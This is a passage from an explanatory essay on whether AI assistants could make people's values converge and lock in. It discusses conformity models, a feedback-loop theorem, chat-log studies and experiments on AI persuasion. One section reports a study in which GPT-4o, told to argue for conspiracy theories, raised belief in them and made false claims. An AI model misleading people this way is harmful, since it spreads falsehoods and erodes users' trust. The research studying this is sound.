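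People are more likely to move apart on contested political questions, but only if assistants strengthen their users' views or differ from one another more than their users already do. Assistants that merely flatter people will mostly leave existing divisions in place.

The little evidence on how users weigh career against family comes from Americans and points to neither convergence nor divergence. Convergence would probably appear first between countries, if it appears at all, because the populations whose values differ most from the assistants' usual leanings have the furthest to move.

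Whether users become more alike also depends on whom they would otherwise have asked. In a village where nearly everyone puts family first, a woman offered a job in the city will get much the same advice from all her neighbours. If she and some of the others ask an assistant instead, views within the village may become more varied, because some people will accept the assistant's points and others won't. At the same time, the village as a whole may become more like the city.

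## Could a convergence of values become permanent?

Suppose the village becomes more like the city, and ten years later everyone there stops using the assistant. Their old priorities might return, much as the shift towards personal values in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues had nearly disappeared one task later. Or the villagers might hold one another to the new priorities and pass them on to children who have never used an assistant. That would be lock-in, because the new values would have persisted without the assistant that caused them.

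### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher William MacAskill popularised the idea in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools, and sees a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" in history. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls this pattern one of the book's contentious claims.

EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines the term as a state in which nobody can any longer alter the values that determine the long-term future. But it is often hard to say what people can alter. A dictator may be able to give up power but never want to, a case that MacAskill considers central in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman instead define lock-in in terms of uncertainty. Before global value lock-in,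 powerful people and institutions might end up with any of many different values, but afterwards only a much smaller set has a realistic chance. The three writers mostly have in mind outcomes that last for millions of years.

Finnveden and colleagues' argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Regimes have fallen because of invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion. An AGI that enforced a constitution wouldn't age, could keep copies of itself in many places, and could start up a copy of its original version to check whether its goals had drifted. If such an institution already dominated the world, they think it could probably prevent the other kinds of disruption too. They claim only that this would be feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

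In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over and imposes its values. In the other, competition gradually selects the values that spread best, without anyone imposing them. Hanson also doubts that immortality keeps values stable, since cities and firms can last for centuries while their values change a lot. Similarly, a company can store an AI assistant's model forever, but it usually replaces the model within months.

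If an assistant that gives slightly slanted advice caused lock-in, it would do so because people learn from it and from one another. The assistant wouldn't have to take over, and its values wouldn't have to win any competition on merit. *What is lock-in* would call this accidental lock-in, because nobody intends it. The paper also suggests measuring lock-in by choosing a feature of the world, setting a margin of error, and checking whether the feature stays within that margin for a long time. By that standard, a ranking of career over family that lasted for three generations might count, although that is a very short time compared with the futures that Finnveden and colleagues discuss.

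A brief convergence of values could have very long-lasting effects if people made a hard-to-reverse decision during it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that has secured ten years in power uses them to secure another twenty, and then another forty. Likewise, a majority that held a value for only a decade could write it into a constitution, or into the goals of the AI systems that run its institutions, where it might remain after most people had stopped holding it.

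### Conformity as a brake and then a lock

Conformity keeps a rare value rare, while a single source that everyone consults can spread it. An illustration can combine the two. Let p again be the share of people who rank career first. In each round, people first copy one another with conformity of strength D. A fraction m of them then adopt the assistant's ranking, which is always career first:

p′ = (1 − m)[p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)] + m

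Subtracting p from both sides and rearranging gives the change in one round:

p′ − p = (1 − p)[m − (1 − m) D p(1 − 2p)]

The first term in the square brackets is the assistant's push. The second is the resistance from conformity, which works against the career ranking as long as fewer than half of people hold it. The resistance is weak when hardly anyone holds the ranking, because there is little to suppress, and weak again near 50%, where neither side has much of a majority. It is strongest at p = 1/4, where p(1 − 2p) equals 1/8. A ranking that starts near zero therefore takes over only if

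m / (1 − m) > D / 8

With D = 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.05, so m has to exceed about 0.048. This produces very different outcomes from similar assistants:

| Share adopting the assistant's ranking each round (m) | Starting share who rank career first | Result with D = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0% | Stalls near 10% |
| 0.03 | 45% | Takes over |
| 0.05 | 0% | Takes over, reaching half after about 80 rounds |
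| 0.06 | 0% | Takes over, reaching half after about 30 rounds |

At m = 0.03, the tipping point is a share of about 40%. The ranking falls back to 10% if its share is below that point and spreads through the population if its share is above it. At m = 0.05, the share grows very slowly as it passes 25% and takes about 80 rounds to reach half, then only about ten more to reach 90%. Someone measuring the share during the slow stretch could easily conclude that the assistant had almost stopped having an effect.

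Now suppose that everyone stops using the assistant, so that m drops to zero. If 45% of people rank career first at that point, conformity pushes that share back towards zero. If 55% do, conformity pushes it towards 100%, and it passes 90% in about 14 rounds. So conformity slows the spread of the ranking at first, but can later sustain it without the assistant.

The model predicts a change that survives the assistant's removal but can be reversed if m is large enough. If the company retrains the assistant to put family first, the family ranking is now the rare one and faces the same threshold. An assistant with m = 0.03 could have spread the career ranking from 45% to everybody, but it couldn't bring the family ranking back from near zero. An assistant with m = 0.05 could, in about as many rounds as the original change took.

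Nobody has measured m or D for values, and the result depends on how they compare. If D is 0.04 instead of 0.4, an assistant needs an m of only about 0.005. Experiments have often found weak conformity, which would make it easier for an assistant to change a population's values but would also leave little to hold the change in place. With no conformity, even a tiny steady lean by the assistant is eventually enough for the ranking it favors to take over. After the assistant has gone, the new ranking stays at whatever share it had reached until something else changes it. If people's temperament or circumstances keep drawing them back to their old priorities, as in the model with a personal anchor, the population may never pass the tipping point.

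### Counting the same evidence twice

An assistant can also learn from the people it advises. Suppose the woman with the job offer tells her assistant that people who stay near their parents regret it. The company later trains a new model on conversations like hers, and when she asks again, the new model's reply is that many people regret staying. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects her own opinion.

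Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this feedback loop. In the model, N agents (one AI and N − 1 human users) try to estimate an unknown number, μ. At every step, each agent takes its own measurement of μ, which is right on average but contains random error. The AI also learns each user's current belief, and each user learns the AI's, but users don't learn one another's. Each belief has a precision, defined as one divided by its variance, which measures how confident the agent is.

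Two further numbers describe trust:

- **λ1** is how much of a user's stated precision the AI accepts when it learns from that user.
- **λ2** is how much of the AI's stated precision each user accepts.

A value of 1 means taking the other side's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. The agents combine their own measurements with what they hear, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. This would be the right method if the two were independent, but they aren't, because the AI has learned from the users.

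Consider what happens to one unit of precision that every user has. The AI counts λ1 of it from each user, or (N − 1)λ1 altogether. When the AI reports back, each user accepts a fraction λ2 of that total. One round trip has therefore turned each user's one unit into

(N − 1)λ1λ2

If this number is less than 1, the echo dies away. If it is greater than 1, the echo grows exponentially while real measurements accumulate at a steady rate. New evidence counts for less and less, and the group becomes ever more certain of an answer it will never correct. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group converges on the exact truth with probability zero above this threshold and probability one at or below it.

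With N = 101, there are 100 users. If λ1 and λ2 are both 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. Raising both to 0.11 gives 1.21, so each round trip multiplies the echo by 1.21. After 50 round trips, the echo is almost 14,000 times as strong, although each user has taken only about 100 measurements. People who discount the AI's confidence by almost nine-tenths can therefore still lock in a false belief, even if the AI discounts each person's confidence by the same amount.

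Qiu and colleagues also extended their model to let trust vary between users and over time. They found that lock-in still occurs if the product of the two kinds of trust, summed over all users, stays above 1 by some margin and trust changes slowly enough.

### Does the theorem apply to values?

The paper warns in a footnote against reading the threshold as alarmingly low for an assistant with a billion users, because people tend to trust each source less as the group gets larger. A poll of five million strangers may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gives each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), so that all of them together count as one person, N cancels out of the formula and the product is just λ2. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Real training probably falls somewhere between counting a billion users as one witness and counting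 them as a billion independent ones. Either extreme would be foolish, the second because people who have all been talking to the same assistant are not independent.

Trust may also change through experience. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes how communities whose members watch one another use an assistant can settle into well-judged trust, collective overreliance or shared scepticism, even when they start with almost identical rules of behaviour. If so, two countries with the same assistant could end up on opposite sides of Qiu's threshold.

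The theorem also counts any belief that isn't exactly right as "false", so a group that settles on a false belief can still be close to the truth. In the example with trust of 0.11, the first ten rounds of measurements make up about 60% of the weight in the final belief, however long the process runs, so early noise gets locked in. But the random errors of 100 people mostly cancel out, and by a rough calculation, the typical error of the locked-in belief is only about 3% of the typical error of a single measurement. The danger is much greater if everyone starts with the same mistake, because shared mistakes don't cancel.

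The AI in the model starts with no opinion and learns like everyone else, so the theorem also doesn't describe a developer who spreads a chosen value. The process that amplifies early noise would presumably also amplify a confident opinion that a developer built in at the start, along with whatever the first users happened to believe. The developer would therefore have a head start but would not control the outcome.

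The hardest assumption to apply to values is that μ exists. People can measure rents, but they can't measure how much a career should matter compared with a family, and there may be no correct answer. People's experience could serve as the measurements. The woman might move, get the promotion, and find that she misses her parents more than she expected. If she had heard for years that people like her thrive in such jobs, she might blame her unhappiness on a bad month. Lock-in would then mean that people stop learning from how their choices turn out, which would be a loss even if no ranking of values is true. This is an analogy, and the theorem doesn't prove that it holds.

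### A simulated population

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, using the small model GPT-4.1-Nano to play both 100 people and an authority whom they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds:

- Public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election.
- Population decline is a great thing for future generations.
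- *Citizens United*, the US Supreme Court ruling on political spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics.
- The judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

In each round, the authority read the group's beliefs and stated one of its own, and then each simulated person updated their own belief. Another model scored every belief from 0 to 1. Beliefs about Ginsburg started in two clusters, but after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. On all four topics the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and this result was consistent across eight runs with different topics or starting beliefs.

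The instructions account for some of this. The simulated people were told that the authority had expertise and that they themselves were keen to update their beliefs. They were also told to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which ruled out many moderate answers. The authority had to pick the one existing belief that best represented its own, so its reply left out minority views. The simulated people did not talk to each other or receive new evidence. Qiu and colleagues would like later simulations to include new evidence, because lock-in requires people to keep a belief despite evidence against it.

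Language models are also doubtful stand-ins for people. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) notes that they converge to an unnatural degree and are poor at reproducing how people update their beliefs. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), groups of models typically reached a consensus even without a central authority, and the position they reached seemed to depend on the subject and the model's own biases. So convergence in such a simulation is roughly what one would expect with or without a feedback loop.

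Agreement isn't necessarily permanent, even among language models. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) ran 72 simulations with groups of one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B. In every run, the group reached a consensus and later left it. The group was in agreement again at the end of 31 runs, but it never stayed in agreement throughout the last 20 rounds. A study that stopped at the first consensus would have recorded 72 cases of lock-in. The simulation by Qiu and colleagues ran much longer than that, but it never removed the authority to test whether the beliefs would persist.

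### Traces in real conversations

For evidence from real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models on a third-party website. It covers about a year and contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. The researchers removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated.

The researchers used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, such as "government" or "prenatal checkup", and sorted 5.4 million of them by meaning into a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and general ones near the trunk. They measured diversity by taking random pairs of concepts and finding the smallest branch that contained both. Abortion and contraception might share a small branch, while abortion and fasting might share only a large one. If most pairs share small branches, the conversations cover similar topics. The score runs from 0,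 when every concept is identical, to 1, when all are unrelated. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

One prediction was that the diversity of what users wrote would fall over time. For value-laden concepts, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When the analysis covered all concepts, it fell among GPT-3.5 Turbo users too. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved specialised work from one model to the other, but say that this wouldn't explain such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

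The other prediction was that the trend would bend downwards whenever a new version of a model replaced an old one, because the new version had learned from more recent human writing. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch is better evidence of causation than a slow decline. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches in the data. The results for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo were the most robust. For the January 2024 version, two of the alternative measures showed falls that could easily be due to chance, and one showed a weak upward change.

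A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them. More version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two associations were statistically significant. The association for the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

Even a solid result would not settle the central question, because the data show which topics users raise, not what they believe about them. Two people who ask about abortion may want opposite laws, and a student may ask about it only for an essay. The measure would show low diversity if users all wrote about the same five moral issues, even if they disagreed bitterly about each, and high diversity if they wrote about hundreds of issues and agreed on all of them.

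The timing also makes the feedback loop a less likely explanation for the bend in June. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo were about three months apart. In that time, people would have had to absorb the older version's leanings and express them in writing, and OpenAI would have had to train the newer version on that writing. It seems more likely that the new version handled some requests better or worse than the old one and that people changed what they asked for. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. They think companies with their own chatbots could run much better tests by randomly assigning users to different versions.

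### Fixed, retrained and personalised assistants

A feedback loop doesn't always make people more alike or preserve an assistant's original leaning. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) compares three kinds of assistant in a model of writing style. Each author has a preferred style that never changes, and in the long run writes in a mixture of that style and the assistant's, where c is the assistant's share.

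The mathematics concerns how often people use words and constructions, but the same averages work for positions on a scale. Suppose two people prefer 3 and 7, the assistant starts at 8, and c is 0.5. In the long run they end up here:

| Assistant | First person | Second person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Shared, always at 8 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Shared, retrained on what both people write | 4 | 6 | 2 |
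| Personalised, with two-thirds of its updates from its own user | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Personalised, with all of its updates from its own user | 3 | 7 | 4 |

Retraining moves the point on which people converge, but it doesn't bring them any closer together than a fixed assistant does. The retrained assistant starts at 8 and ends up at 5, the average of what the two people prefer, and it would end up there from any starting point. This is nearly the opposite of the lock-in hypothesis, in which feedback preserves early accidents. It happens because the two people are always pulled somewhat towards their own styles. If they copied the assistant completely (c = 1), the formula would break down, and the starting positions would matter again.

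Real assistants probably fall between the fixed assistant and the retrained one. Companies train them on new human writing, but also use post-training to teach each version the company's own rules. If OpenAI taught the same lean to every new version of ChatGPT, training on its users' writing would never remove that lean.

Personalisation preserves differences. In simulations with 100 authors, a measure of diversity ended at about 0.06 when every assistant learned from the whole population and at 0.17 when each learned only from its own user. Of the shared assistants, the retrained one left somewhat less diversity than the fixed one, partly because some authors conformed more than others.

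In this model, people go back to their preferred style if the assistant disappears, so none of the outcomes is lock-in. Thejaswi and colleagues also let authors choose how far to conform, weighing the rewards of standard prose against the loss of their own voice. Authors conform more than would be best for the group, because each ignores how much others value the contrast. But an author's best choice doesn't depend on what other authors do, so if editors stopped rewarding the standard style, authors would drop it without waiting for others to go first. A convergence of values may be harder to reverse, because acting on a value can depend on what other people do. A person who wants to leave work at five to see her parents may find that hard while all her colleagues stay until eight.

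An assistant that closely follows each user's values can cause a different sort of rigidity. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled personal assistants that learn their users' values and then pull users towards those past values. Meanwhile, circumstances change, and different values come to suit them.

Suppose the best-suited position on some scale moves by 0.01 each round, and experience closes 10% of the gap between a person and that position. Without an assistant or any influence from others, the person trails by 0.1. Suppose an assistant also pulls the person 10% of the way towards its estimate of their position, and that estimate closes 5% of its gap to the person's actual position each round. The estimate trails the person by 0.2, so the assistant pulls the person back by 0.02 each round. The person then needs to gain 0.03 a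 round from experience to keep up, which requires a gap of 0.3, three times the gap without the assistant.

The model assumes that people use an assistant more when it matches their current values, even if both are out of step with the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this possibility a trust trap, and they conclude that assistants should adapt as their users change. The trap wouldn't make people alike, since each would stay close to their own past values. A user who trails by 0.3 is still changing, so the trap only delays change unless the assistant stops updating altogether.

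### Telling lock-in from a passing trend

A fall in diversity can't show lock-in by itself, because fashions also make people more alike for a while. The most direct test is to remove the suspected cause, for example with the long trial described earlier, in which people use a career-first or a family-first assistant for months and then all switch to the same one.

That experiment could not detect entrenchment that depends on a majority, because its participants would still live among people who had used other assistants. It would be better to study a whole school or town, or a country that suddenly lost access to a popular assistant. The combined model predicts that, after the loss, the new value would persist in places where more than half of people already held it and fade in the others, whereas a passing trend would fade in all of them.

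Another clue is whether people who have never used an assistant hold the value. If teenagers without access pick up the new ranking of career and family from their parents and teachers, the value can now spread without the assistant. If the ranking is common only among current users, and people lose it when they quit, its spread still depends on the assistant.

The double-counting model, unlike an ordinary trend, predicts that people will become more confident in their beliefs about facts without learning anything new, and that the same contrary evidence will move them less each year. Researchers could test this by repeating an experiment every year in which they show people equally strong contrary evidence on a question that people often discuss with assistants. Comparing the results with those for questions that people rarely discuss with assistants would help rule out a general rise in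 stubbornness.

Developers could test the other half of the loop by training one copy of a model on writing from before assistants became common and another on recent writing, with identical post-training, and comparing their leans. A stronger lean in the second copy would fit the idea that models inherit their predecessors' values through people, though people's values also change for other reasons. A lean that stayed the same or weakened would better fit the model of a retrained assistant.

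Permanence would also depend on whether the alternatives vanish. A value that 5% of people still hold can recover if circumstances change or an assistant begins to favour it, but once nobody holds it, people can't pick it up again by conforming to others.

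## Would convergence be harmful, and what would limit it?

Whether the loss of a value matters depends partly on the value. Few people regret, for example, that hardly anyone now defends slavery. Agreement can also be useful in itself, because people who accept the same facts can at least argue about what to do. Some writers therefore hope that assistants will make people's views more alike.

### The case for convergence

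The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026) that social media shifted influence from experts to the general public and that assistants are shifting some of it back. Language Log credits him with the word "technocratising" for this shift back to experts. Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes media that make people's pictures of reality diverge, such as the printing press, from media that make them converge, such as American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts. Matthews thinks assistants, like network television, make people's pictures of reality converge.

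His main example is Grok. In January 2026, an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, and Elon Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. When X users asked Grok, which Musk's company makes, about this, it contradicted him. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

This reasoning depends on three premises. First, models have to give most people much the same answer, which is plausible because they learn from similar text. Second, those answers have to follow expert opinion. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* points out that newspapers and academic publishers make up a far larger share of the training text than of the internet, and that post-training pushes models further towards mainstream views. Third, people have to accept the answers. An assistant makes this easier because it never gets impatient or condescending, and people can concede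 a point to it in private without losing face.

The remaining premise is that AI companies profit from accuracy. Social media companies sell attention, which a false post can hold as well as a true one, but AI companies mostly sell useful work. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) gives the example of a law firm, which won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong. Chris Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* reports Williams's point that false or dangerous answers also bring legal and reputational risks.

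This incentive protects accuracy only where someone can catch an error and is harmed by it. A lawyer soon finds out that an assistant has made up a case, but customers won't notice that its advice gives careers slightly too much weight, so they won't cancel a subscription over it. On values, companies probably face more commercial pressure to have their assistants give whatever answers users like.

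The premises have some support on factual questions. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes a study of about 1.56 million requests in which users on X asked Grok or Perplexity, another chatbot, to check a claim. On 188 posts that professional fact-checkers also rated, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok did about as well as a professional, but the professionals often disagreed, so there may be less expert consensus to converge on than the argument assumes.

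According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Williams himself calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own use of assistants. Others doubt that there is so much damage to undo. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) argues that social media amplified polarisation but didn't cause it, and that traditional outlets such as Fox News did more. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still follow little political news whatever AI can do, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce.

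### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories provide the strongest evidence that conversations with a model can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied 2,044 people who each believed a conspiracy theory. Some discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it, and the rest discussed something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, so someone who started at 80 out of 100 would end up at about 64. The effect was still there two months later.

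In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about this study because its researchers had found errors in the public data and in how they applied their screening rules. The corrected data, released in September, still show a fall of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

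The arguments seem to account for most of the persuasion. In an experiment that PsyPost describes, belief fell by about 12 points whether the researchers presented the source as a machine or as a human expert.

A model has fewer facts to draw on just after a shocking event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging people not to jump to conclusions.

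The later effects were mixed. When a second gunman targeted Trump two months later, people who had talked with the model about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on what people believed about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

All of these models had instructions to argue against conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, gave some models the opposite instruction. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for it or against it. The changes in belief are in points out of 100:

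| Version of GPT-4o | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and people trusted AI more after it had misled them than after it had corrected them. So these models aren't inherently more persuasive when they argue for the truth. The instruction made GPT-4o better at debunking the theories than at spreading them, but an owner can leave it out. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were mostly false, perhaps partly by leaving out the evidence against them.

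In the same paper, however, belief in the theories fell below its starting level after a second conversation corrected the false claims. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

The people who most need an AI assistant's corrections may be the least inclined to trust them. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), Americans used ChatGPT to check claims about the climate, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible than other participants did.

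### Agreement on facts and agreement on values

The woman with the job offer and her brother could agree on everything an expert could tell them, including the salary, the rents and how long their father is likely to stay well, and still disagree about whether she should go. Neither would necessarily be wrong. Economists can estimate how rent control affects the supply of housing, but they aren't trained to weigh a tenant who might have to leave against a stranger who can't find a flat.

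Facts can still change attitudes, and often should. The ADL, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported an experiment in which fact-based conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and made people more favourable towards Jews, according to its *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Those people may have kept the same values and stopped believing something that had seemed to justify hostility, and it is hard to object to convergence of that sort.

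The problem with a shared picture of the facts is that it tends to include value judgements. Matthews gives an example from network television. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorialising" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who were challenging racial segregation on buses. A few years later, Smith could say the same things on air without trouble. In the picture of reality that viewers shared in 1961, opposing segregation counted as a breach of neutrality.

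According to Hvylya, Williams accepts that experts are often biased and wrong, and that assistants might reduce the diversity of opinion. He also describes the outlook of the Western liberal establishment as "technocratic progressivism". If that is accurate, giving influence back to experts would also strengthen one side of some political arguments. A conservative who asks an assistant for facts about vaccines may also get its views on gender.

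### A few companies in the middle

Assistants may end up with only a few owners, much as network television had three. *The Argument* notes that only the largest companies and states can afford the computing power for a leading model, and that the companies hire from the same few thousand researchers. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) says that earlier, much less capable AI had already amplified the power of a few corporations over people's lives. Roper thinks the public is swapping one set of media owners for another that has even less interest in challenging the powerful.

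A company would have a commercial incentive not to mislead people about facts, and its rivals' answers would expose it if it did. Musk's attempts to change Grok's politics suggest that this is hard to do without visible damage. An authoritarian government would worry less about customers, and Vox considers whether one might program the major assistants to support its own account of events.

A company could more easily get away with a model that favors particular values, since this doesn't make the model worse at legal research. The company needn't intend it. If a handful of companies each make the same unexamined choice about what good advice looks like, a billion people get advice based on a choice they didn't vote for and couldn't easily find out about.

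### Why moral diversity may be worth keeping

One reason to want people to hold different values is that some values will turn out to be mistaken. Suppose five advisers each have an 80% chance of being right, independently of one another. The majority will be right about 94% of the time. If all five instead repeat what one assistant told them, and it is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, and none of them will object when the assistant is wrong. This argument holds even without a moral truth that experts could look up, because people can come to regret how they have lived, and others who lived differently can show them an alternative.

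John Stuart Mill made a related argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people needed different "experiments of living" because nobody can tell in advance which ways of life will go well. If everyone in the village leaves for the city at 25, young people there never see how life turns out by 60 for someone who stayed near their parents.

A recent model makes the value of variety more precise, though for skills. In Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Learners typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary, with a spread of β, and a few do better than the person they copied. In a group of N people, the formula they use for learning implies that the best skill changes in each generation by about

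β(0.58 + ln N) − α

With the invented values N = 100, α = 4 and β = 1, the best skill rises by 5.18 − 4 = 1.18 per generation. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both α and β. If people let AI do most of the work, both fall by half. Average results improve at once, because learners fall short by less, but growth drops to 0.59 per generation. If people use AI only for suggestions, α falls by 20% and β by 5%, and growth rises to 1.72. In the paper's own simulations, groups that relied heavily on AI started ahead, but groups that used it lightly overtook them after 18 generations. Heavy use still spread, because it gave individuals better results in the short run.

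In the model, everyone can see who is most skilled. People have no such score for comparing ways of life, so the model supports Mill's argument only to the extent that they recognise a better life when they see one.

Convergence would also be unfair to minorities, even if the majority is right about what suits most people. Suppose putting career first suits 80% of people. If an assistant persuaded everyone to do it, the other 20% would end up with lives that suit them less. Any who resisted would be disadvantaged too, because employers, schools and housing developers plan for the majority.

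The obvious reply is that much moral progress has consisted of convergence. A country where 40% of people defended slavery would be more morally diverse than any country today, and much worse. The same goes for denying women the vote. This reply is strong for values about how people may treat others, but much weaker for values that mostly concern a person's own life. People need to agree that a daughter may decide for herself whether to move away, but not on what she should decide.

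Even where convergence would be progress, assistants may not push people in the right direction. An assistant trained on the writing of 1800 would quite possibly have presented slavery as a question with two respectable sides. Abolitionists were a minority who could win people over because they had an argument to make and opponents to argue against. How people come to share a value therefore matters, as well as which value they share. People who were persuaded by arguments can change their minds again when they hear a better one, but people who share a value because an assistant always mentioned one consideration first may not know that there was ever anything to argue about.

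### Comparing assistants with citizens' deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge a model's influence on people's opinions without first agreeing on which opinions are right. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens gives its opinions on some policies, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the policies in small groups, questions competing experts and then gives its opinions again. If talking to a model changes people's opinions the way a deliberative poll does, that is some reason to think the model's influence is benign.

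Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They then recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted with it about travel.

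Support for proposals tended to move in the same direction in the conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. This association was statistically significant for both the questions about chatbots and the other political questions, but it didn't appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had much the same effect on people's views, although participants rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and less convincing than most of the others.

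The conversations did not make people's opinions more similar, however. Deliberation had reduced the standard deviation of opinions by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations were followed by an increase of about 0.1. That increase may be partly due to chance, since it wasn't significantly larger than the control group's (p = 0.07). Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations barely changed it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with users more than political opponents would, but they didn't test this.

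The match with deliberation is encouraging but easy to overrate. A correlation shows whether two sets of changes go in the same direction, not whether they are the same size, so a model that shifted people's views three times as far could score just as well. The match may also arise because deliberative polls and models both pass on the same expert opinion, since experts choose the polls' briefing material and models learn heavily from what experts write. In that case, their agreement would be little evidence that the opinion is right.

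Deliberation is also a disputed ideal. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the ideal treats citizens as disinterested individuals, whereas real democracy depends on lasting groups with competing interests that must bargain with one another. In the essay's example, American doctors, patients and donors' families took ten years to agree on an algorithm for allocating kidneys. They never reconciled their ideas of fairness, but they found a compromise most of them could accept. A conversation with an assistant doesn't give anyone practice at this kind of bargaining, even if it moves opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll.

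Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method comes from Western liberal traditions and that all of their participants were American. They also note that a model might sometimes influence people for the better where deliberation wouldn't. The method is also harder to justify for values. It makes sense to ask what citizens would think about taxes after discussing them, because they have to reach a joint decision, but they don't have to reach one about how much a career should matter.

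### Remedies and their costs

In the pull model, a remedy can change the assistant's position, the strength of its pull (m) or, less obviously, the rate at which people produce new differences (E). Cutting m from 0.05 to 0.025 roughly doubles the long-run variance, from about 10E to about 20E. But if E also halves, the variance stays about the same.

The simplest change is to have the assistant present several positions instead of one. ChatGPT's texts on Swedish policies show that a model can do this routinely. In the earlier example, an assistant that always gave the majority's answer turned a 60:40 split into unanimity. One that made a fair case for both rankings would presumably leave supporters on each side. But the assistants in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues recommended nothing and still shifted people's values for a while, so a balanced format doesn't guarantee a neutral effect.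 Someone also has to decide which positions to include. Presenting settled facts as open to debate misleads people. And a user who wanted an answer may just get a longer reply.

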